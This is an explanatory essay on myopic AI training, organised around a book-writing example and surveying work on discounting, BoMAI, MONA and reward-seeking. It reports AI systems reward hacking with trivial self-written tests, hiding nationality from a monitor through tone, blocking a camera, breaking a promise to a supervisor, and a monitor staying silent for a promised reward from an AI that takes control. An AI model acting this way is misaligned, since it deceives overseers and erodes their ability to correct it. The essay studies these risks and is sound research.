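
A backup made on day 5 of the sleep-book run is useful only if something goes wrong later in the month. The benefits of extra processors and of staying switched on also come later. AI researchers call a system *myopic* if it gives no weight to consequences beyond some short time limit. A sufficiently myopic system would have no reason to seek any of these things, but it would also have no reason to read a paper on day 3 for a chapter it will write on day 20.

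### Three meanings of myopia

When developers train a model by trial and reward, the training strengthens each action according to its *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from that point on. Alex Mallen gives the standard formula in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026):

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose each day is one step and a finished book earns 100 points on day 30. On day 1, that reward is worth 100 points if $\gamma$ is 1, about 4.7 points if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and nothing if $\gamma$ is 0. For a system with a discount factor of 0, only the reward for the current step counts.

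Other researchers call a system myopic if it ignores everything beyond the current episode. Such a system can plan a month ahead if the episode lasts a month.

In the discussion under *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Evan Hubinger describes myopic systems as ones whose objective is only about their own action, and not about what the action does to the world. This sense of myopia isn't really about time, so an output-directed goal is myopic even if the output takes a month to produce.

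To see how these differ, suppose the sleep-book system has three opportunities on day 5. In the first two rows of the table, we assume its goal is to get high scores.

| Kind of myopia | Build an index that saves time from day 6 on | Post fake reviews to sell next year's sequel | Flatter the person who scores today's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero discount factor, one step per day | No reason | No reason | Has a reason |
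| Indifference beyond the 30-day episode | Has a reason | No reason | Has a reason |
| Indifference to what the output causes | Has a reason if the output is the whole manuscript | No reason | No reason |

The flattery is easy to overlook. A short horizon does nothing to stop a system from manipulating someone whose verdict arrives within that horizon.

### Short-sighted training and far-sighted thinking

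Developers can set the discount factor in training to zero, but they can't directly set the trained model's goals. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Hubinger make this distinction by calling what the training environment gives out "reward" and what the agent internally tries to maximise "utility". They conclude that myopic training might produce myopic thinking but doesn't guarantee it. For example, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, language models trained only to predict the next piece of text still produce coherent paragraphs.

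A system can also think far ahead without caring about the future. Hubinger's example is a machine whose only goal is to produce the answer that an imaginary hierarchy of people would give if they could consult one another at enormous length. These people would think about distant consequences, so the machine must too, but only to match their answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this doesn't remove the far-sightedness. If a machine designs a device that works as intended for days, the work itself is far-sighted, however we describe the parts that did it. Another commenter restated this as a kind of conservation law, which Yudkowsky endorsed: plans that reliably achieve chosen distant effects must come from reasoning about distant effects. Hubinger agreed but thought such reasoning was safe if the machine had no motive to deceive anyone. A third participant, speaking for Yudkowsky's view,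 replied that deception comes from the same kind of reasoning that makes a machine useful, so an imitation good enough to be useful might reproduce the deception too. Hubinger proposed imitating only processes that wouldn't deceive.

The conservation law seems to hold for a book. If the eight chapters fit together on day 30, something planned them. It could have been the model, a person who wrote the outline, or whoever decided which steps to reward.

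### The button

A system that is planning to deceive its developers gives up something now to gain something later. It might do dull, honest work during testing so that they deploy it. A system that never makes such trades has no reason to do this. Xu and Hubinger give the example of a machine that imitates a person one step at a time. It would never suggest an unusually simple plan just to make the person's next steps easier to imitate.

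*Open Problems with Myopia* tests this argument with a button. Pressing it gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it every time. Xu and Hubinger treat refusing to press as a warning sign, even though it looks like ordinary prudence, because a deceptive agent also gives up present reward for future reward. They want an agent that reliably presses, and they found several ways a myopic agent might not.

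One problem is that the agents in successive episodes run the same program, so they probably make the same choice. If they all press, each gets +1 from its own press and −10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9, whereas each gets 0 if none of them press. An agent that considers what agents like itself will do therefore doesn't press, and it scores nine points more even though it doesn't care about the next episode. Philosophers call this superrationality. An agent that considers only what its own action causes will still press, because its predecessor has already chosen and pressing adds a point either way.

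Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it assigns probability $p$ to being past step 1,000, it expects to gain $1 - 10p$ from pressing, so it won't press if $p$ exceeds 0.1. Xu and Hubinger compare this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will have in society. Similarly, an agent that can't tell training from real use may consider both when it acts.

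An agent can also be perfectly myopic and have the wrong goal. If its goal is "do not press the button", it will never press it, even though it isn't considering any future reward. Any series of actions fits some myopic goal, just as it fits some utility function, so myopia alone can't show that a system is safe. Xu and Hubinger don't expect training to produce many goals like this. But myopia also doesn't prevent a system from misunderstanding what people want. They imagine a machine that sees a person buy paperclips, concludes that people like to acquire them, and turns the universe into paperclips.

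They suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", a way of choosing that never involves cooperating with copies of oneself or reasoning about which step one is on. A commenter compared this to crocodile wrestlers, who hold the animal's jaws shut because the muscles that open them are weak. Another commenter argued that common training methods already push reward-seeking agents towards the selfish choice in such games, at least if they meet similar ones in training, but still worried about agents that are unsure where they are. These problems arise only if a machine reasons about its copies or its own position, and the page reports no case of a real one refusing the button. But people hoped that myopia would work for very capable machines, which are the most likely to reason this way.

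### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

A predictive system can cause trouble within a single step. If the sleep-book system were scored only on accuracy, it would have no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling forecast of the editor's decision to another, but many scoring methods also reward certainty. Suppose acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. A self-fulfilling forecast that gives acceptance a probability of $p$ then has an expected penalty of $p(1-p)$, which falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

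| Self-fulfilling forecast | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 |

A system that optimizes its score on this one forecast should predict near-certain rejection, because that prediction puts the editor off the book and so makes the forecast more accurate. A discount factor of zero doesn't help, because the penalty for a wrong forecast falls in the current step. Indifference to consequences would help, because the system would then try to predict the editor's decision without choosing its forecast to influence that decision. Bengio and colleagues' consequence-invariance aims at this indifference.

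### A machine in a locked room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to make a short horizon safe by sealing the computer in a room with a human operator. They call their design BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. At each step the computer prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero. There is also a time limit.

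BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward for that episode, so taking over the world would not increase the reward it maximises. It may still try to influence the operator, who is inside the room and hands out the rewards.

The machine has to learn how the world works. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions. This happens more often when the machine expects to learn more from the mentor. In the other episodes, the machine follows the plan that is best under the world model it considers most probable. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's episodes become increasingly rare, that the machine's predictions about its own actions approach the truth, and that it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

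These results assume that the possibilities the machine considers from the start include the truth about both the world and the mentor. To guarantee this, the machine has to consider something like every computable world, so nobody could run the full algorithm.

The safety proof has to account for the possibility that the machine might believe its reward is whatever number ends up stored in its memory, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all its experience equally well. But a machine with the first belief has a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes the stored number.

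Cohen and colleagues address this by giving more initial weight to models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, every ten extra cells cut that weight by a factor of about 1,000. A model of the room alone should need fewer cells than one that also tracks how the machine's actions affect the outside world and, through it, the reward. If so, the probability that the machine goes on using dangerous models forever approaches zero as $\beta$ does.

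The "if so" is a second assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. It comes from a public leaderboard of game-playing programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and it doesn't establish how many episodes must pass before the machine is safe. Even a safe machine may do bad work, because it learns to convince the operator, and a convincing answer isn't always right. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can keep adjusting a machine that gives bad answers but has no incentive to take over.

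### Is a month a short time?

The sleep-book system has a deadline, but it still interacts with the outside world. It searches archives and emails researchers, and what those archives and researchers do can affect the book before day 30. If the whole run is one episode, caring about nothing after day 30 rules out plans aimed at results next year, but not overloading an archive in week two or preventing a shutdown in week three.

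The operator could lock the system in a room with the 400 papers and no internet. That would make the argument for BoMAI apply much better, but the system couldn't find out about a retraction unless someone told it. The operator could also divide the run into 30 one-day episodes. On day 5, the system would then have no reason to protect its power supply or take notes for day 6.

Mallen points out that an episode is defined by shared reward, so it needn't match any unit that people would naturally recognise. If one copy of the model drafts chapters and another earns its own reward for finding errors in them, the checker gains nothing by hiding the drafter's mistakes, even though both run on the same network. If developers instead give a single score to the combined work of many separate runs, all of those runs belong to one episode.

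The length of an episode limits what an AI can do before its reward arrives. Mallen thinks an AI rewarded after one small job is unlikely to have time to take power from people irreversibly, but an AI that regards its whole deployment as one episode might find taking power a workable strategy. In real use there may be no reward at all, so the model's horizon depends on what it learned to treat as an episode. A model trained on single paragraphs might treat each paragraph as the whole job, while one trained on finished books might treat the month's work as one job.

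An AI could also care about a period shorter than an episode. Mallen contrasts a system that wants a high reward for the whole episode with one that wants a high return only for its current action. Suppose the only reward comes on day 30 and $\gamma$ is 1. Every action then has the same return, and the two systems behave identically. Now suppose the developers also score each step separately. The drafting step on day 12 can earn 0.3 more by using up the search budget, but this lowers the checking step's score on day 13 by 0.5. If the developers credit each step only with its own score, the system that cares about its current action uses up the budget. The system that cares about the whole episode doesn't, because it would lose 0.2 overall.

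Such selfishness could help prevent a takeover. An AI couldn't easily take over the world in one action, so it would have to cooperate with itself across several, and at each one it would have a selfish reason to leave the risky part to another. If it gained control of the rewards during one action, it would also have no selfish reason to reward the actions that helped. But Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because rewarding them would take almost no effort or resources, and even a slight regard for its other actions could be enough to make the AI do it.

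### Offers from outside the episode

An episode limits which actions share a reward, but the reward can arrive long after those actions end. If the developers score the sleep book by its first year of sales, the score comes a year after the work ends on day 30. A system that cares only about this episode's reward then has a reason to care about next year's reviews and who will be in charge of the scoring.

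Someone else could also promise to change the score. Mallen describes an AI that is supposed to report another AI's misbehaviour. The other AI might argue that once it is in control, it will go back and reward the monitor for staying silent. Keeping that promise would take very little effort, so the monitor might expect the reward even if nobody mentioned it. Mallen hopes that monitors will be too short-sighted to care. One suggested precaution is to delete the records of their work so that nobody can train on them later, but the other AI might find a different way to reward the monitor.

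More speculatively, an AI might expect some future AI to take over and reward everyone who helped. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation built by such an AI to influence its choices, a possibility Mallen credits to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. This resembles the problem of the button with the unknown step number, because the system cares only about its present reward but is unsure who is giving it. Mallen also suspects that short-sighted goals don't last, because even a slight long-term aim gives a system a reason to shape its own future motives, while a wish for immediate reward doesn't.

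### Who plans the book?

Scoring each step alone would remove much of the trouble, but someone still has to make the steps add up to a book. The method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind gives this job to an overseer. They call it *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Training rewards each step by itself, but part of the reward is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. In a state $s$, the trained system should choose

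$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary training would add the expected rewards from all later steps.

Suppose the system writes a checklist for chapter six on day 12, then writes the chapter on day 13 and earns a score for meeting the checklist.

| Checklist | Overseer's score on day 12 | Score for the chapter on day 13 | Total |
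|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Demanding | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Ordinary training favours the easy checklist because it makes the next day's score easier to earn. MONA favours the demanding one as long as the overseer rates it higher, because only the overseer's score counts on day 12. The overseer can do this without realising that the easy checklist is a trick.

This trick is an example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step reward hacking when it requires at least two steps. They prove that under MONA, the system has an incentive at each step to influence only that step's state, reward and approval. The system may still try to fool the overseer within a step, so they recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

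### Three experiments

The first experiment closely resembles the checklist. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not asked to check whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act like a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it.

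After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and then wrote code that returned any list unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. Over ten repetitions of the experiment, MONA earned less of the official reward but did better on tests that the model hadn't written.

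In a 2025 interview with David Lindner, who worked on the experiments, Daniel Filan objected that an easy test can be correct, so a rater that checked only correctness would not favor harder ones. Lindner agreed that the rater probably also had a slight preference for thorough tests, and argued that a human overseer would too. MONA removed the reward for setting up later cheating, but the good tests may also have depended on that preference.

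In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. With the invented data, cheating could earn a higher reward. The applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time, because the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

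The model given ordinary training scored above 0.4, but it conveyed nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and an English teacher's identical finances as "leaving very little disposable income". A monitor looking for mentions of nationality barely penalised it, with penalties below 0.002 out of a possible 1. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions. The experiment was repeated five times.

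The monitor did not cause the secrecy. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus, and the results hardly changed. In a follow-up to *MONA* three months later, they suggest that earlier safety training had already taught the model not to mention nationality. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore be a less reliable way to catch bad reasoning than one would hope.

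The third experiment allowed longer plans but used a much simpler world, a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The designers wanted it to push in one box, at which point the camera would detect the box and end the game. But an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both. With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent did what the designers wanted, and with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. An agent that started out blocking the camera every time also stopped doing so under MONA, so MONA doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the trick.

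Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment. They expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude in a simulated auction, but the agents never settled on collusion, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents it.

The evidence comes from two-step tasks and a tiny grid, all designed to reward cheating, while the sleep book takes hundreds of steps. The one later replication, also on small grids, adds little.

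*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the ideal approval with overseers that had to learn what to approve, and found no reward hacking. But its runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The paper also warns that its simple overseers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

### What approval costs

Overseers can reward only the plans whose value they can see. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. But overseers can still reward good moves they wouldn't have found themselves. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is an expert's exact estimate of how well the expert would do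 from each position, a perfectly trained system does at least as well as the expert and may do better.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was unfair to MONA, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. Filan proposed testing this directly by training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. We would learn more from that than from arguing about one move. Lindner was optimistic because judging a research proposal is much easier than inventing one.

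In the programming experiment, MONA didn't really reduce performance, because the reward it gave up came from cheating. It should reduce performance more when the reward is accurate and the best plan is hard to understand. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought people could usually detect and correct.

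### Approval can bring the long term back

In 2020 the alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued that an overseer's approval can reintroduce the incentives that myopic training is supposed to remove. Filan retells the objection with an AI that writes a book. The AI writes a first paragraph, and the overseer imagines how the book will turn out. The book will be propaganda for AI, but the overseer either doesn't notice or sees only that it will sell. The overseer approves, so training strengthens the first step of a long manipulative plan, even though training took no later steps into account.

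Lindner accepted that such a plan could earn the highest approval, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because training improves a model by small changes and the early steps of a manipulative plan usually look odd to an overseer. Filan replied with the example of an AI that designs chemicals and happens to make one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer foresees feeling pleased and approves it without asking why, and each slightly stronger version earns a little more approval. Lindner answered only that this case seemed improbable.

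They agreed that the danger comes from an overseer who can predict a plan's good result but not how the plan achieves it. An overseer who can't foresee the result won't reward the plan, and one who sees the method will reject it. Lindner thought the dangerous case would be rare for a person thinking a plan through, but conceded that it could happen with a prediction market, where some traders might spot the method and bet on its success.

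This happened in the loan experiment. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the trained model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decisions, and nationality began to affect those decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on how it turned out. An overseer who instead waits for the real result and uses it to reward every step has recreated ordinary training.

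Ngo's objection seems right about what approval can teach. If the overseer of the sleep-book system approves whatever seems likely to get the book accepted, the system learns to work towards acceptance, one step at a time. It may feature paper B on day 3 for the editor's sake without looking past day 3. MONA leaves the choice of aim to the overseer, but it limits such plans to those whose value the overseer can foresee, which should exclude many of the worst ones.

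Hiding the persuasive parts of the work from the overseer might prevent some manipulation, but Xu and Hubinger point out that it also makes the overseer worse at judging where the work is heading. An overseer who responds by rejecting anything doubtful will approve only steps with obvious, immediate benefits, and so might reject merging chapters five and six after the retraction on day 14.

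## What training on long tasks teaches a system to pursue

Suppose the developers trained the sleep-book model by having it write thousands of earlier books. Each finished book earned a reward of 1 if a grading program accepted it and 0 otherwise. The model now produces acceptable books almost every time. Its goal might be to finish each book as specified, to get a high score, or to bring about something that tends to result from finished books, such as a large readership. As long as the grading program is accurate and good books attract readers, all three goals lead to the same book and the same reward, so the developers can't tell from the rewards which goal the model has.

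Once conditions change, the aims can lead to very different behaviour.

| Situation after training | Wants the book as specified | Wants a high score | Wants many readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program checks everything accurately | Writes an accurate book | Writes an accurate book | Writes an accurate book, if readers prefer one |
| The program checks only that citations exist | Writes an accurate book | May attach real citations to invented findings | May exaggerate the findings |
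| The operator cancels the book on day 20 | Has little reason to continue | Stops if stopping scores well | Has a reason to publish anyway |

Reward is only one influence on which aim a system develops. In a model of training from Redwood Research, a pattern of thought becomes more common if it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, but some patterns are also more likely than others from the start. When several aims earn the same reward, this initial likelihood determines which one develops.

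What a system learns from training can depend on what it learned before. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* describes a study of this from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The researchers first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by pro-American values, and another copy on documents that explained them by affordability. They then trained both copies on the same statements about cheese, such as liking cream cheese and not Brie de Meaux. The first copy went on to take pro-American positions on policy, while the second came to prefer accessible art and fashion. The researchers used examples and haven't tested the method against reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. But earlier training may matter there too, because a score of 1 for a finished book carries even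 less information about the reason for finishing it than a statement about cheese does about the reason for liking it.

### Is it simpler to ignore the world?

If several aims would earn the same reward, a system may be more likely to learn the simplest one. Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen argued in 2024 that an AI able to do hard, new science would be approximately consequentialist, meaning that it would choose actions for their results. They had in mind work on the scale of curing cancer, which involves many obstacles that nobody has met before. A commenter called simon objected that some problems don't require an AI to consider how its answer will affect the real world, and that for those problems it is simpler to ignore the effects. For example, a chess program must predict its opponent's replies, but it doesn't need to predict how a win will affect its owner's career.

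Barnett and Gillen's side of the exchange accepted this for chess and for proving theorems, where people can write down what counts as a solution without mentioning the future. A cure for cancer is different, because people can describe success only as a state of the world in which the patient is alive and healthy. A description of the right treatment that never mentions patients may exist, but nobody knows it, and it is probably complicated. They also doubted that training would favor the aim that needs the least computation. An AI is useful for this kind of science only if it can handle new obstacles, so they considered that ability much more important than saving computation.

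Another possible approach raised in the discussion was for the AI to judge its designs by what would happen in an abstract, hypothetical world. simon agreed that this was more or less the idea for engineering problems. An AI designing a fusion reactor could test it in a simulation, and simon suggested leaving out detailed information about people who might obstruct its construction. An AI that knew about them could start planning around them. The reply was that this AI would still be choosing designs for their consequences, so its task would be no simpler in program length or computing time. It would resemble a consequentialist agent somewhat detached from reality that couldn't learn or consider obstacles its designers had left out.

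Deciding what to leave out of a simulation is difficult even when politics isn't involved. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* uses the example of an AI that designs rockets by launching them in a simulated world. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the simulation's designers have to drop some details, and to choose which ones, they must already know a lot about how real rockets fail. They can make the AI safer by leaving out hostile politicians, but if they also leave out a cause of engine failure they don't know about, the AI's rockets will explode.

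Writing a book falls between playing chess and curing cancer in how much success depends on the outside world. Whether each claim matches its source depends only on the text and the papers, and the system can replace a retracted study without predicting what will happen after publication. Here simon's argument seems right. But whether a chapter is clear or enjoyable depends on readers, and nobody has defined enjoyable prose without referring to them. Developers could ask another model how a typical reader would respond, which applies the hypothetical-world method to books. An error in the imaginary reader is much less serious than an error in the imaginary rocket, since it would probably just make a chapter dull. Training on actual sales would remove this protection, because a model could then earn more reward by learning to influence buyers.

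### How a step becomes a goal

Human judgement can distort a reward even when the judges know what they want. People often approve of a step because they expect it to lead to a good result. An operator may prefer a day of note-taking to a day of drafting only because they think the notes will improve the book. A reward function learned from that choice could reward note-taking for its own sake.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a small error of this kind can ruin the result. They distinguish the true reward $r$ of being in some state from its value $V_*$, which also counts the rewards that the best policy will earn later, measured relative to that policy's long-run average. A learned reward $\hat r$ confuses the two to degree $\beta$ if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

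$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

At $\beta = 0$ the learned reward is correct, and at $\beta = 1$ it consists entirely of value.

We can adapt their three-state example to a system that writes one book after another. Research takes 100 days on average and earns nothing. Each day of revision loses 1 unit, and the finished book earns 100 units the day after. The system then returns to research. The best schedule is to revise each book for one day, which earns an average of 99 units every 102 days, or about 0.97 a day. But the system can also choose to stay in revision indefinitely.

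Suppose the learned reward gives 5 units for each day of revision, because the raters knew that revision leads to finished books.

| Policy | Learned reward per day | True reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each book and start the next | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Revise the same book forever | 5 | −1 |

A system that maximises the learned reward never finishes a book and gets the worst possible true result in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait for another chance long enough. With the numbers here, a $\beta$ of just over 0.02 is enough.

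A common method of learning rewards can cause this confusion. It assumes that when people compare two stretches of work, they count only the rewards within each stretch. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider what each stretch will lead to, and each stretch is a single step, the method learns value instead of reward. With longer stretches, it learns a mixture of the two.

The problem arises only when the best state is hard to reach often and some useful step towards it is easy to repeat but unrewarding in itself. Long projects often meet both conditions. A deadline limits the damage, because the sleep-book system could revise for three weeks and still deliver its manuscript on day 30. A system that produces books indefinitely has no such limit. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example, and they don't expect real learned rewards to fit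 their definition exactly.

### Goals that outlast the episode

A model's aims can also extend further into the future than anything its developers measured. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith defines the *intuitive episode* as the unit developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, since no later event could have affected the updates. It may be much shorter, but developers can't assume it matches the intuitive episode.

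Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a choice similar to the button problem. Each day, which the developers call an episode, an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, one common training method taught agents to take the point. Another method, Q-learning, sometimes taught them to give almost 90% of the time, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future episodes. Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards received with each choice. An agent that usually gives will usually receive 10 points from the day before, and these points raise the average for giving, so training can reinforce giving even though taking would earn the agent more that day.

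Even if developers set the incentivized episode correctly, a model's aims may extend beyond it. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes could learn to want gold coins over all time, because the two aims may lead to the same behaviour during those ten minutes. The unlimited aim might arise more easily because it is simpler. It might also survive despite getting slightly less reward, since training doesn't remove every imperfection. Carlsmith compares this to human evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who try to influence the world a trillion years from now.

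Developers may deliberately encourage longer-term aims. A company that wants long-term profit can't wait decades to score each decision, so it might reward decisions that look profitable in the long run. The model could learn to impress whoever gives the rewards, but if they are good enough judges, its best strategy may be to care about long-term profit itself. The same could happen when an overseer approves steps of the sleep book for their later usefulness.

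Selection among trained models can also extend the horizon. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train 1,000 agents to play the strategy game StarCraft, let each play 100 games, and keep the agent that does best in the last one. This favors agents that sacrifice some early games to do better in the last one. A publisher would do something similar if it trained ten book-writing models on month-long runs and kept the one whose books sold best over the following year. Carlsmith thinks this selection may often be much weaker than the training itself, because it chooses among whole models instead of adjusting each one in detail.

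Training may also select against some distant aims. In a companion section, Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages so he can donate them to animal charities, while Fred loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will interfere with his work. Similarly, a model that wrote about sleep only to reach some distant end might write slightly worse books than one that cared about the books, and training could favour the latter. This argument works if a model's aims affect how well it uses its abilities, as they seem to in people. If a model can apply its full ability to a task whatever its aim, as a good spy can, the two models will earn the same rewards.

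### Which habits spread

Developers would like to predict which aims will spread before training a model for a month. One way to do this comes from evolutionary biology. The Price equation relates the change in how common a trait is to how closely the trait goes together with success. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar w}$$

Here $s$ records whether an attempt shows the trait, $w$ is how strongly training favours the attempt, and a bar means an average. The covariance is positive if training favours attempts with the trait more, on average, than attempts without it.

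Suppose the sleep-book model tries to guess what the checking program tests for in 40% of its attempts. Those attempts pass 75% of the time and the others 50%. The average pass rate is 60%, and the covariance between guessing and passing is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.06. If training makes each attempt more common in proportion to how often it passes, the share of attempts with the habit rises by 0.06/0.60, or 10 percentage points, to 50%. After ten rounds at the same pass rates, it would be about 97%. If no attempt showed the habit at the start, the covariance would be zero and the habit wouldn't spread.

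*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on small language models and in an artificial setting where each prompt has a fixed set of possible actions. In the artificial setting, rewards depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality, and the researchers varied how closely a trait of the actions correlated with that quality. Even though the reward function stayed the same, traits became more common when they correlated with reward and rarer when they correlated with failure. A book-writing model could therefore become more anxious about its grader without anyone rewarding anxiety, if its anxious attempts passed more often.

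*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) introduced a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

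For example, suppose 10,000 training attempts are split evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind could prove useful in 1,000 attempts if there are ten kinds, but in only ten attempts if there are 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader wants and providing it could prove useful in all 10,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. In that model, each tenfold drop in how common the reasoning is at the start multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

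This is a good argument that varied training favours general strategies, but it doesn't show that training will select reward-seeking. Following the instructions is just as general a strategy. If graders score 98 out of 100 tasks as the developers intended, the two strategies can get the same reward on all 98. Any advantage for reward-seeking must then come from the other two tasks, where the grader rewards something other than following the instructions. Reducing the number of badly graded tasks may therefore matter more than reducing variety, which developers need to train a capable model.

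### Does the model work for its grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this effect in a real model. They measured reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To change that belief, they trained copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents that treated the grader's preferences as established facts. The documents described what people or graders liked and never showed an AI acting on those preferences. Stating the preferences in a prompt wouldn't have been reliable, because a capable model might recognise a test and respond accordingly.

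Each experiment also needed someone who disagreed with the grader. If a model learns that graders reward a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. The researchers therefore trained one copy to believe that the grader preferred style $f$ and another party preferred the opposite style, and trained a second copy to believe the reverse. Their measure is

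$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader likes } f) - R(\text{other party likes } f)$$

where $R$ is how often the copy uses style $f$. Suppose the sleep-book model writes short chapters 70% of the time when it believes that graders like them and publishers don't, but 20% of the time when it believes the reverse. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with publishers would have a negative gap. The researchers mostly converted the rates to log-odds first, so that a style which was already very common or very rare could still show a change.

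They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, having trained one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

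Højmark and colleagues then examined four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks and on a test involving promises, but weaker and less certain on two of the other main tests.

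The promise test pitted finishing a task against honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete the task without that tool. One copy believed the grader rewarded completion at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other believed the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in percentage points |
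|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before training on any of the documents, so the documents didn't make an honest model dishonest. The bigger change was the drop to 9% when the model believed that the grader valued honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Its honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well. In a second test, which involved falsifying reports for a regulator, the gap was also small for the early version and large for the late version.

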